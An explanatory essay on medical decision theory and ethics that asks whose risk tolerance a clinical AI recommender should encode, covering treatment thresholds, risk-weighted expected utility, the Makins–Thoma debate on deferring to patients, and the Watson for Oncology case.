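# Whose risk tolerance should a clinical AI recommendation encode?

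## What a treatment recommendation adds to the facts

A clinical recommender is any AI system that outputs a suggested test or treatment. Some are risk scores, which turn a few measurements into a probability and apply a cut-off to it. Others are language models that take a written case and return written advice. Doctors and patients use them when outcomes are uncertain. A blood thinner, for example, may prevent a stroke or cause a major bleed, and nobody can know beforehand which patient will have which. Two people who agree on the chances may still disagree about taking the drug, because one dreads a stroke more than the other or is less willing to take risks with health at all. Any recommendation therefore relies on some weighting of the outcomes and some attitude to risk. Whose weighting and attitude it should use is a question for medical ethics and for decision theory, the formal study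 of choice under uncertainty.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who has long been at the 10th percentile for height. His growth hormone level is borderline, and he has no known mutation that would explain his stature. His doctors must decide whether to recommend two years of daily hormone injections. Experts dispute the diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy comes from how people weigh risk against benefit. An endocrinologist may weigh rare adverse effects against a gain that will probably be small or zero. The boy may think that even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth the trouble. Better data on the hormone would not settle that part of the disagreement.

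### From probabilities to a decision

Decision analysts separate the probability of an outcome from its value. They express value as a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person, usually with death at 0 and full health at 1. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so calculating it requires both utilities and probabilities. If an operation restores full health nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the patient at 0.5, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, holds that a person should take the option with the highest expected utility. *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) points out that this rule is the foundation of the standard tools of medical decision analysis.

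The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the rule a form that a clinician could use, in papers of 1975 and 1980. Take a patient who may or may not have a disease, a treatment that helps the ill and does some harm to the well, and no further test to order. Write p for the probability of disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, lay out the comparison:

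Expected utility of treating = p × U(ill, treated) + (1 − p) × U(well, treated)

Expected utility of not treating = p × U(ill, untreated) + (1 − p) × U(well, untreated)

Let B stand for the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, which is U(ill, treated) − U(ill, untreated). Let H stand for the net harm of treating someone who is well, which is U(well, untreated) − U(well, treated). Treating has the higher expected utility when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, and a little algebra turns this into

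p > H / (B + H)

The left-hand side covers how likely the disease is. The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, which reflects the stakes. These depend partly on medical facts (how well the treatment works, how often it causes side effects) and partly on how a person feels about the results.

Clinicians do something like this without the algebra. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a clinician may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is toxic, so a clinician who sees a suspicious lung lesion will want to be nearly certain it is cancer before starting treatment. Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a diagnostic test as an option, which splits the single threshold in two. The clinician should withhold treatment below a "testing"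 threshold and treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold. The test is worth its risks only between the two.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, still uses this half-century-old model to frame the choice between watching a patient and treating aggressively, as when a woman at risk of breast cancer chooses between regular mammograms and either preventive drugs or a mastectomy. Manski notes that clinical researchers and biostatisticians estimate the probabilities of illness, while health economists study patient welfare. But a comparison that leaves out welfare still makes assumptions about it. Manski shows that ranking two treatments in a trial only by how many people fall ill under each is a special case of the model, in which every healthy outcome has utility 1 and every ill one has utility 0, whichever treatment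 the patient had, so side effects are ignored.

### Opposite advice from the same number

Suppose an AI system puts a patient's probability of disease at 0.18, and the treatment always cures the disease but gives everyone who takes it the same side effects. Two patients both rate untreated disease at 0.80 and full health at 1, but one rates life with the side effects at 0.98 and the other at 0.95.

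For the patient who says 0.98, H is 0.02 and B is 0.18, so a missed disease is 9 times as bad as needless treatment and the threshold is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.10. For the patient who says 0.95, H is 0.05 and B is 0.15, so a missed disease is only 3 times as bad and the threshold is 0.25. The system's probability of disease, 0.18, lies between the two thresholds. Going without treatment has an expected utility of 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.82 × 1 = 0.964 for both patients, which is worse than 0.98 and better than 0.95. The first patient should therefore have the treatment and the second should not, although they differ only by 0.03 in how they rate some side effects.

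We can also work backwards from a risk cut-off to the weighting of harms it implies. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who will order a prostate biopsy once the risk of high-grade cancer passes 10%. Those are odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor is in effect treating a missed cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a cut-off of 50%, which can look neutral, treats a missed disease as exactly as bad as a needless treatment. Few patients would agree to that for a cancer. Leaving out the cut-off doesn't help either. Vickers and colleagues observe that if a model gave a risk of 40% and nobody could tell whether that was high or low, nobody could use the model to make a decision.

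Pauker and Kassirer's formula suits a disease that the patient either has or lacks at the moment of choice. Many drugs have a different job, which is to prevent an event such as a second blood clot. Here the event defines the disease and is also the harm to avoid, so the original formula would count it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues get round this by taking the underlying predisposition as certain and putting the threshold on the risk of the event instead. The patient should take the drug when that risk, without treatment, is greater than

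(relative badness of the drug's harm × chance of that harm) / relative risk reduction

In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of those who take it. A patient who finds the two equally bad should take the drug if their risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug worked twice as well, the threshold would fall to 5%. If the patient found the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack, the threshold for the original drug would rise to 20%. A trial can establish how well the drug works, but not how bad the patient considers a stroke compared with a heart attack.

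The 9-to-1 patient and the 3-to-1 patient would get the same advice if the probability were 0.01 or 0.90. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable for anyone to demand more than a 20% risk before agreeing. By their reasoning, a man at 40% should have the biopsy whatever his preferences, while the right choice for a man at 8% depends on them. Health researchers call the second man's choice a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the options are all medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. Ozdemir, Veldwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, start from the same premise, that no single option is best for everyone because people value benefits, risks and side effects differently. In terms of thresholds, a decision is preference-sensitive when the probability falls inside the range of thresholds that reasonable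 people hold.

### A second way to differ

The 9-to-1 patient and the 3-to-1 patient differ in their outcome weights, meaning how good or bad they find each possible result compared with the others. People can have the same outcome weights and still prefer different treatments. Philosopher Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives an example. A patient with a life-threatening condition has two treatments to choose from. Neither affects quality of life, and the patient values every remaining year equally.

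Treatment 1: lose 2 years of life for certain.

Treatment 2: a 10% chance of losing 18 years, and otherwise no loss.

The expected loss under Treatment 2 is 0.10 × 18, or 1.8 years, which is less than 2. Someone who cares only about the average will choose Treatment 2. Many people would rather give up the two years than run any risk of losing eighteen, and Thoma finds that choice intuitively just as rational. By stipulation, these people do not value the later years more than the earlier ones. They differ in their risk attitude, which is how much weight they give to the chance of worse outcomes relative to the chance of better ones, apart from how good or bad they find each outcome.

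The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the distinction with two people who, for unrelated reasons, both prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys a second cup as much as the first, but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum for a possible extra. Ordinary expected utility theory can describe either preference only by assigning the second cup less utility than the first, which is true only of the person who cannot tolerate it.

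Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in 2013, gives risk attitude a place of its own. Order an option's outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, then add each step up to the next-best outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(probability of outcome 2 or better) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of outcome 3 or better) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

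The function r is the person's risk function, which never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, its curve lies below that straight line, so uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability and the person is risk-avoidant. If r is concave, the person leans towards gambles.

If each lost year counts as −1, Treatment 1 in Thoma's case has a value of −2 under any risk attitude, because its outcome is certain. Treatment 2 has a worst outcome of −18 and a 0.9 probability of doing 18 years better than that, so its value is −18 + 18 × r(0.9). With r(p) = p, this is −1.8, and Treatment 2 is better. With r(p) = p², r(0.9) is 0.81 and the value is −3.42, so Treatment 1 is better. The two treatments are equally good when r(0.9) is about 0.889, which is very close to the risk-neutral value of 0.9, so raising p to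 a power of about 1.12 is enough to change the choice.

The same adjustment lowers the treatment threshold. For the 3-to-1 patient, maximizing expected utility meant not treating at a probability of 0.18. With the same utilities but r(p) = p², going untreated is worth 0.80 + 0.82² × 0.20, or about 0.934, which is below the 0.95 for treatment. The threshold drops from 0.25 to about 0.13, and the recommendation changes to treatment. A system that had perfectly recorded how this patient rated every outcome would still give the wrong recommendation if it assumed the patient was risk-neutral.

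Caution led to more treatment here because going untreated was the gamble. It offered both the best outcome (well, with no side effects) and the worst (ill and untreated), whereas treatment led to the same middling result either way. When the patient certainly has the disease and the doubt is over whether the treatment will work, caution favours less treatment. Suppose untreated disease is again worth 0.80, and treatment leads to 0.95 if it succeeds and 0.20 if it fails, with a 15% chance of failure. Expected utility favours treatment, at about 0.84 against 0.80. With r(p) = p², treatment is worth only about 0.74, and a risk-avoidant patient should decline it. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, credit the economist Louis Eeckhoudt with noticing this reversal, which depends on whether treatment narrows or widens the spread of possible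 results. A developer therefore cannot make a recommender cautious simply by having it suggest more treatment or less.

Not all philosophers accept that a rational person may depart from expected utility. Risk-weighted expected utility breaks the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options turn out the same in some event, that event should make no difference to the choice between them. Critics warn that people who violate the principle may make plans they later abandon, and may even turn down free information. The second warning is relevant to medicine, where free information might be a harmless test. Other theorists keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more finely, so that losing 18 years after refusing a small certain loss becomes "losing 18 years, with regret". But the economist Matthew Rabin proved that expected utility also has an implausible consequence. If someone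 who maximises it would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, that person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Hardly anyone would refuse the second gamble however large the gain, which suggests that ordinary caution about small gambles does not come from the way people value money. How people actually behave is less disputed, and Makins cites ample evidence that patients show a range of risk attitudes in choices about their own health.

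Most clinical studies measure outcome weights and risk attitude together, and the pair is broadly called risk preference. A typical result is the maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of a given side effect that patients would accept in return for a given benefit. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, say that this measure conventionally covers one risk at a time, with the others held fixed. A low figure may mean that patients find the side effect dreadful or that they dislike gambling with their health, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. The common ways of measuring utility have a related problem. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, valued three states of imperfect health using both the standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for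 a chance of full health, and the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life the person would give up for full health. The two methods produced significantly different utilities for the same states, but the differences disappeared after correcting for how people weigh losses and probabilities and how they value length of life.

The mixture may do little harm when a patient decides alone, since both parts belong to the same person. It matters more when somebody else chooses, because the chooser can adopt the patient's outcome weights without adopting the patient's risk attitude. Thoma isolates this situation by supposing that the chooser knows the patient's risk attitude and agrees with the patient on the probabilities and the value of every outcome. She then finds three main answers to which risk attitude the chooser should apply. The *deferential* answer is the patient's own, or the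 chooser's best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out. The *required* answer is one fixed attitude for every patient, such as risk neutrality or the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. The *permissive* answer allows any rationally permissible attitude, including the chooser's own.

If a patient would give up the two years for certain, a deferential doctor recommends Treatment 1, while a doctor required to be risk neutral recommends Treatment 2. If the permissive answer is right, two doctors may give the same patient these different recommendations on the same evidence without either making a mistake. Thoma allows for positions in between, and suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger for a proxy, who makes a choice that would ordinarily have been the patient's, than for a policy-maker, whose decision was never any one patient's to make. An AI recommender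 partly fills both roles, because it advises on one patient's treatment at a time, but its developers may have fixed how it weighs risk for all its users.

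## The view that the patient's own risk attitude should govern

Most medical ethicists think that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad an outcome would be. A doctor can describe life after a stroke, but the patient decides how bad it would be. Makins, a philosopher at King's College London, argues that anyone who accepts this should also defer to the patient's risk attitude. His article appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2023 with replies from critics.

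### From outcomes to risks

Makins invents two diseases. Examplitis is mostly benign and has no symptoms, while caseopathy is severe and disabling. One treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis and has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it. The doctor does not know which disease the patient has and must decide whether to give the treatment. Withholding it is the gamble, as it was for the 3-to-1 patient, so a cautious patient has a reason to want the treatment beyond how much they mind the disease or the side effects. A doctor who accepts all of this patient's outcome weights but is more willing to gamble may withhold a treatment the patient would have chosen.

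Makins finds two main arguments for deferring to patients about outcomes, and he extends both to risk. The first is autonomy. People have a right to make their own decisions wherever possible, and when somebody else has to choose for them, the chooser can still respect that right by following their values. This is why advance directives, in which people set out their wishes in case they lose the capacity to decide, carry legal weight even when the wishes seem unwise. A doctor who wants to approximate the patient's own decision also needs to know the patient's risk attitude, because it helps determine that decision.

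The second argument appeals to beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. On what Makins calls the *constitutive* view, well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied. On the *evidential* view, people can want things that aren't good for them, but their preferences are still good evidence of what is, because they are in the best position to judge. Makins sees no reason under either view to treat preferences about risks differently from preferences about outcomes. If a patient prefers the less risky option, that preference either makes the option good for the patient or is good evidence that it is.

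The argument depends on accepting that patients' values should settle how good the outcomes are. Makins challenges people who already accept this to explain why they would not also defer to patients' risk attitudes. Some risk attitudes lead to patterns of preference that many theorists consider irrational, such as those that violate the sure-thing principle. Patients may make irrational choices for themselves, but Makins says he has not established that a doctor choosing for them should follow an irrational preference.

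### Attitudes that patients disown

Makins considers two objections. One comes from Buchak's interpretation of her own theory, in which the risk function describes how a person goes about getting what they want, and is not itself a belief or a desire. People also differ in whether they decide quickly or agonise, and in whether they list pros and cons or trust their gut. Nobody expects a doctor to agonise over a decision because the patient would have. If caution is only another style of choosing, the doctor may have no more reason to copy it.

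Clinicians do respect how patients choose when patients decide for themselves. *Choosing how to decide*, a paper on end-of-life care, notes that a capable patient may pick between two treatments by flipping a coin, although this is not the most rational method. But letting a patient flip a coin doesn't commit the doctor to flipping one for a patient who cannot choose, so the objection stands.

The other objection concerns people who dislike their own risk attitudes. Makins imagines someone who always makes cautious choices about health and regrets it, because caution keeps them from certain benefits that require risk. He also imagines a habitual gambler who takes chances with everything, including medical treatment, and wishes they did not. He writes that it would seem "deeply mistaken" for doctors to defer to either attitude.

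Makins therefore refines the principle to say that doctors should defer to the risk attitude the patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one the patient usually acts on. Philosophers call such an endorsement a higher-order attitude because it is an attitude about another attitude. He borrows the idea from earlier work on autonomy, including that of Gerald Dworkin, who understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept them or try to change them.

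Makins argues that beneficence supports the same conclusion. A smoker who is trying to quit may badly want a cigarette, and the simple constitutive view implies that smoking it would be good for them. A standard repair is to hold that well-being consists in satisfying the desires people want to have. On the evidential view, the preferences people keep after examining them should be at least as good a guide to their interests as unexamined ones, because people draw on self-knowledge when they examine their preferences.

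The refinement can reverse a recommendation. In Thoma's choice between losing 2 years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18, a doctor who went by a cautious patient's past decisions would recommend the certain loss. But if the patient considers this caution a failing and would rather be risk-neutral, the doctor should recommend the gamble.

Makins thinks the refinement also deals with the objection about styles of choosing. Even if a risk attitude is not itself a desire, people can have desires about it, and a doctor can defer to those.

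### Whether people value the chances themselves

Thoma examines the same dispute in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* through a test case. A patient would have accepted the certain loss of 2 years, but the doctor chooses the gamble instead, and by luck the patient loses nothing. Thoma asks whether the doctor failed to serve the patient's ends in any way.

If risk attitudes are merely instrumental, as Buchak holds, the answer is no, because the patient cared about years of life and lost none. Other decision theorists, such as Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, hold that people can value chances for their own sake. On that view the answer is yes, because the patient wanted to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18 years and the doctor imposed it anyway. The patient's anxiety while waiting for the result would not settle the question, because anxiety is an outcome that a doctor can include in the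 outcome weights.

If people value chances for their own sake, deferring to the patient's risk attitude is easy to justify. Safety is then one of the things the patient wants, along with years of life, and any reason to defer to the patient about years of life is also a reason to defer about safety.

If risk attitudes are instrumental, the argument from beneficence fails, because the doctor who takes the gamble is still pursuing what the patient cares about, in a different but reasonable way. Thoma cites an account by Jacob Nebel and Buchak on which, when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about two gambles, it is indeterminate which is better for the patient, whatever the patient's own attitude. Buchak finds it intuitive that we should defer to a person's known risk attitude, but her theory of what risk attitudes are makes that hard to justify by appeal to the person's good.

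Autonomy might still support deferring to the patient's risk attitude, but Thoma is doubtful. She imagines a shopper who habitually takes the left-hand one of two equally good lettuces. Someone shopping for this person would show no disrespect by taking the right-hand one. Risk attitudes may matter more than such a habit, because they may be part of a person's character or resemble resolutions about how to weigh good and bad chances. But Thoma points out that a person with a cautious character might still be happy for someone bolder to act for them.

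That last point also creates a difficulty for Makins's refinement. A patient may approve of their own caution on reflection and still not want the doctor to imitate it. Even if risk attitudes are instrumental, the doctor's reason would have to come from the patient's desire about how the doctor should choose. So it would be better to ask "How careful do you want me to be on your behalf?" than "Are you a careful person, and are you glad of it?" Thoma's problem remains for patients who have no view on the first question. She adds that people may have risk attitudes of both kinds, and that the two would be difficult to tell apart in practice.

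### The published replies

One of Makins's commentators says he ignores the possibility of an objective measure of health, which could conflict with what a patient prefers. Years of life could be a simple measure of this kind. In Thoma's example, a doctor who defers to a cautious patient gives up an average of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, of that patient's life. The commentator also thinks Makins makes the doctor a substitute decision-maker who tries to choose as if they were the patient.

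The charge counts somewhat against deferring to patients about outcomes, but less against deferring to them about risk. A measure of health ranks states of health, but ranking treatments whose results are uncertain also requires deciding how to weigh the chances, and averaging is only one way to do that. The ten weeks are a loss to the patient only if averages are what matter, which is the point in dispute. The commentator also takes Makins to believe that satisfying preferences inevitably improves well-being. That is true of the constitutive view, but Makins offers the evidential view as an alternative, and it allows that preferences can be mistaken. An objective measure would weaken the evidential argument only where patients' preferences turned out to be a poor guide to that measure.

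Another critic argues that neither autonomy nor beneficence can justify deference on its own, and that appealing to autonomy alone overstates the value of choice in itself. This objection matters most if Thoma is right about instrumental risk attitudes, because autonomy would then be the only remaining argument for deference.

Several replies are about the refinement. *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* notes that Makins considers deference practical as well as right, because one can reliably find out patients' attitudes. He points to methods that financial planners and management consultants use to measure risk attitudes. But a questionnaire may show that a patient is cautious without showing whether the patient approves of that caution. Other commentators raise the case of patients who have never expressed a view about their own risk attitude and are unwilling to, or who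 have lost the capacity to do so.

The same group asks where the hierarchy ends, since a patient might have a third-order attitude to the second-order one, and so on. This seems a minor worry, because few people have third-order attitudes, and a doctor who asks whether a patient is comfortable deciding in a certain way can accept the answer without asking about higher orders.

Their remaining complaint is more serious. If only attitudes that people have reflected on count as autonomous, then patients who have never thought about their own caution have no autonomous risk attitude for the doctor to respect. A view meant to oppose paternalism would then let the doctor set aside what these patients plainly want. Makins sometimes writes of the attitude a patient endorses and sometimes of the attitude the patient *would* endorse. The second wording covers unreflective patients, but it requires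 the doctor to guess what they would endorse, and the guess could easily favour the doctor's own opinion. A more modest rule would be to follow the attitude the patient shows unless the patient disowns it. Doctors could still set aside the attitudes that the regretful worrier and the regretful gambler disown, but they could not overrule anyone else.

Two replies discuss mental health. Many people with obsessive–compulsive disorder judge their own behaviour excessive, which makes them resemble the patients Makins had in mind. But one commentator argues that recent research leaves it unclear how far, if at all, their risk attitudes are irrational, and so whether doctors should exclude those attitudes when choosing for them. Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), in *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, warn that a clinician who aims to defer may become less curious about what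 a patient wants. They favour a relational understanding of autonomy, in which people work out their wishes partly through their relationships with others. Their criticism would apply especially to a recommender that scored each patient's risk attitude once and kept using that score.

Another reply confuses two meanings of "higher-order risk attitudes". Economists use the term for properties of the third and fourth derivatives of a utility function, which they call prudence and temperance, whereas Makins uses it for people's attitudes to their own risk attitudes. But the reply also observes that risk attitudes vary with the domain and the wording of the question, which is a problem for deference with or without the refinement.

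A commentator on UK law offers the reply that best fits the situation of an AI recommender. UK doctors must involve patients in decisions and obtain their consent, so they rarely just "give" or "withhold" a treatment, as in Makins's example. But they do decide beforehand which reasonable options to offer the patient. On this reading, Makins is asking doctors to consider risk attitudes when they choose those options. A patient can refuse any option offered, but may never hear of a treatment the doctor left out.

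In *Defending deference*, Makins (2023) answered the commentaries and stood by the refined view that autonomy and beneficence both support deferring to risk attitudes that patients reflectively endorse.

### Watson for Oncology

The argument for building deference into machines is older than Makins's article. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made it about values in general in 2019, in a dispute that *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) later revisited. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which took in a cancer patient's clinical details and classed the possible treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended.

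Chemotherapy regimens may trade length of life against comfort in different ways, as *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* points out, so ranking them involves a value judgement, even though the resulting list can look like a summary of the evidence. Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and took no account of its quality. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* discusses the practice under the heading of "machine paternalism".

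McDougall was concerned that the ranking served the same goal for every patient, although some people with terminal cancer prefer palliative care to more chemotherapy. She was also concerned that doctors and patients might take the ranking for the right answer, because nothing encouraged them to see it as a value judgement. She did not think it was enough that patients could discuss the list with their doctors. She thought that the patient's values should determine the order of the list, and that a patient who can only react to a finished ranking has a smaller part in the decision.

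McDougall's remedy was "value-flexible" design, in which the system can work with different values for different patients. It goes further than value-sensitive design, an established approach in which designers identify the values at stake and build a product to support them. Those designers usually look for values that a whole community shares, whereas McDougall wanted the system to accommodate patients who disagree with one another.

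McDougall's criticism was about how outcomes are weighted, such as length of life against quality, but it also applies to risk attitudes. A system that ranked treatments by their average results would treat all patients as risk-neutral, even if it let them adjust how much quality of life counted.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied to McDougall that software which can process so much data is well placed to take patients' values into account, and better placed than overworked oncologists. He also argued that Watson only gave advice, and that the doctor and patient still made the decision. He held that respect for autonomy requires the patient's involvement in the decision but not in the advice. He even worried that including the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and "not purely medical".

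These points are in tension. If Watson ought to take account of personal values, as Di Nucci says in making the first point, it is hard to see why doing so would make its advice worse. The distinction between advice and decision works well for a system that only supplies evidence, but Watson also ranked the options, and no ranking of treatments that differ in both survival and comfort can be purely medical. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that she had never claimed such systems were simply a menace. She also saw opportunities in them, since a well-designed system could prompt doctors and patients to talk about what the treatment is for.

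Debrabander and Mertes proposed an empirical test of whether a system like Watson helps or harms autonomy. The test could use value-congruence, a measure of whether patients end up with options that match their values. Researchers already use it to study decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help patients choose.

Watson for Oncology ended before it became value-flexible. An investigation by the health news site STAT, which Scientific American carried in 2017 as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had supplied its recommendations. Patients elsewhere were therefore getting those doctors' judgement through a computer. STAT later obtained internal IBM documents, which KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For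 Patients* summarises. The documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed these largely to training on a small number of made-up cases.

IBM discontinued the product in 2020, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. Lohr (2021) reported in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that the company had settled for humbler plans for Watson as a whole. McDougall's criticism would have applied equally to a system that gave excellent advice on how to live longest, so these events don't vindicate it. Bioethicists have since raised the same concern about language models. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, which explores how GPT-4 could imitate different styles of doctor–patient communication, repeats the warning that an AI system that ignores a patient's values could bring paternalism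 back.

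## The view that one standard should apply to everyone

Someone could agree with McDougall that Watson for Oncology had the wrong standard and still want a single standard for everyone. A single standard would treat like cases alike, without anyone having to measure each patient's risk attitude. Supporters disagree about what the standard should be. Some favour risk neutrality, some favour the typical values of a population or an expert panel, and others favour caution whenever a patient's own attitude is unknown.

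### Risk neutrality about health

Risk neutrality is standard in much of health economics. Economists who assess whether a treatment is worth its cost usually count quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. They calculate these by multiplying years of life by the utility of the person's health in those years, so two years at 0.5 count as one QALY. As *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* explains, analysts often measure how people value states of health without mentioning risk, then work out the average number of QALYs each treatment would produce. That makes the analysis risk-neutral, whatever the patients' attitudes to risk. In the choice between losing 2 years for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18, it favours the gamble for everyone.

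Designers of AI systems tend to arrive at risk neutrality in a different way. According to Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), they usually write an objective function, which scores how well each outcome meets the system's goals, and then program or train the system to get the highest average score. This makes the system risk-neutral about whatever the function measures, even if the designers never meant to take a position on risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the newest language models are also close to risk-neutral, with Claude Opus 5 an exception.

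In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, the philosopher Zhao argues that risk neutrality is morally right in nearly all decisions, even for people who are not risk-neutral by temperament. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. A risky response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, while a safe response will certainly save 400. Many people would choose the safe response, which Zhao accepts seems permissible for a single decision. But if disease agencies faced a hundred such decisions with independent results, always taking the risk would have less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people than always playing safe. Zhao argues that over a long enough series, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the higher average every time. By "extraordinarily" he means people who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1-in-1,000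 chance of losing $10.

A conclusion about a series of decisions is harder to apply to a single decision. Zhao first argues that people who want a certain pattern of choices over a lifetime should follow it on each occasion, much as they might exercise today for their long-term health. He also argues that people should follow the rule they would want everyone to follow, because nobody has grounds for exempting themselves. He concedes that the lifetime argument does not cover someone with few decisions left, or a decision whose stakes far outweigh those of all the others.

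Both exceptions fit patients. Someone with a life-threatening illness may face few further medical gambles, and losing 18 years could outweigh everything else at stake in their care. The doctor or the developer faces the long series of gambles. Zhao's argument about rules could still apply to them, but he sets aside decisions that would break a moral constraint, including constraints on actively imposing risks on people. Someone who favors deferring to patients can say that gambling with a patient's life against the patient's known wishes breaks such a constraint. This objection is weaker when a public body divides a fixed budget, because paying for one patient's costly caution then leaves less for others.

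### The values of a population or a panel

A guideline panel writes one recommendation for a whole class of patients, so it has to decide how a typical patient would weigh the outcomes. A developer could do the same with survey data. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* mentions a proposal of this kind by Scharding, who thinks honouring each person's risk attitude is unworkable. On her view, a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, lists an intermediate option in which developers match the system to risk attitudes common in the user's demographic group.

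An average reflects how people feel about risk, which risk neutrality mostly does not. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by the economists Holt and Laury in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and 13–29% were risk-neutral. But an average can be wrong for many of the people it is based on. The two patients whose treatment thresholds were 0.10 and 0.25 have an average threshold of 0.175. A system using that figure would recommend treatment to both at a probability of 0.18, although the patient with the 0.25 threshold should decline it. A panel's members may also not resemble the patients. The couple of dozen New York doctors who supplied Watson's recommendations were in effect a panel for patients elsewhere.

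Language models may have acquired a population standard without anyone choosing it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that the models' risk attitudes fell in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from extreme caution to boldness. The paper suggests that training on human feedback averages out the differences between the people who gave it.

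Someone who thinks recommendations should defer to patients' own attitudes to risk can accept the average attitude of similar patients as the best available guess when a patient's own attitude is unknown. They object to still using the average after the patient has expressed a different attitude.

### Caution by default

Buchak thinks we should be more cautious on behalf of strangers than the average person's risk attitude would suggest. Under her risk principle, we should use a person's own risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. She infers that someone choosing for a group should go by its most cautious reasonable member. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but could repair the belts and make everyone late without permission,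 even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without them. She thinks no reasonable person could fault us for being too careful on their behalf.

Clatterbuck and colleagues disagree. They think a client has grounds for complaint if a financial planner is more cautious than the client, because the planner protects the client's savings but also takes away a chance of larger gains. Treating the missed gain as less serious than a loss already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion. The distinction is even harder to defend in medicine, where a patient who misses a cure may lose as many years of life as a patient harmed by treatment.

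Buchak later defended the principle by arguing that the chooser should give priority to the worst-off of a person's possible future selves. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that this reasoning seems to apply just as well when we know that the person is bold, yet in that case Buchak tells us to defer to them. People also don't seem to follow a rule of caution in practice. A meta-analysis that Thoma cites found that people are sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less.

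Caution can also keep people who are already badly off in that position. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a gamble for another person even if a safer option has higher expected utility. Thoma explains that Hecht has in mind vulnerable people whom the gamble gives a chance of a minimally decent life. Suppose such a life requires a utility of at least 0.6. One treatment leads to 0.4 for certain. Another has a 40% chance of leading to 0.7 and otherwise leaves the patient at 0.1, for an expected utility of 0.34. Risk neutrality and caution both favour the certain 0.4, which guarantees that the patient never reaches a decent life. Jonker, however, thinks that vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when we don't know someone's attitude to risk. Hecht and Jonker could each be right about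 different patients, since a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 may be a catastrophe for one patient and matter much less to another.

*Position* (2025), a paper on health advice from language models, argues that overly cautious answers are themselves unethical and dangerous. But it opposes tailoring the advice to individuals, on the grounds that people should not give AI companies details of their mental health, finances or criminal record. This privacy argument for one standard has little force against deferring to patients about risk, because a system can ask how careful a patient wants to be about one decision without collecting any of those details.

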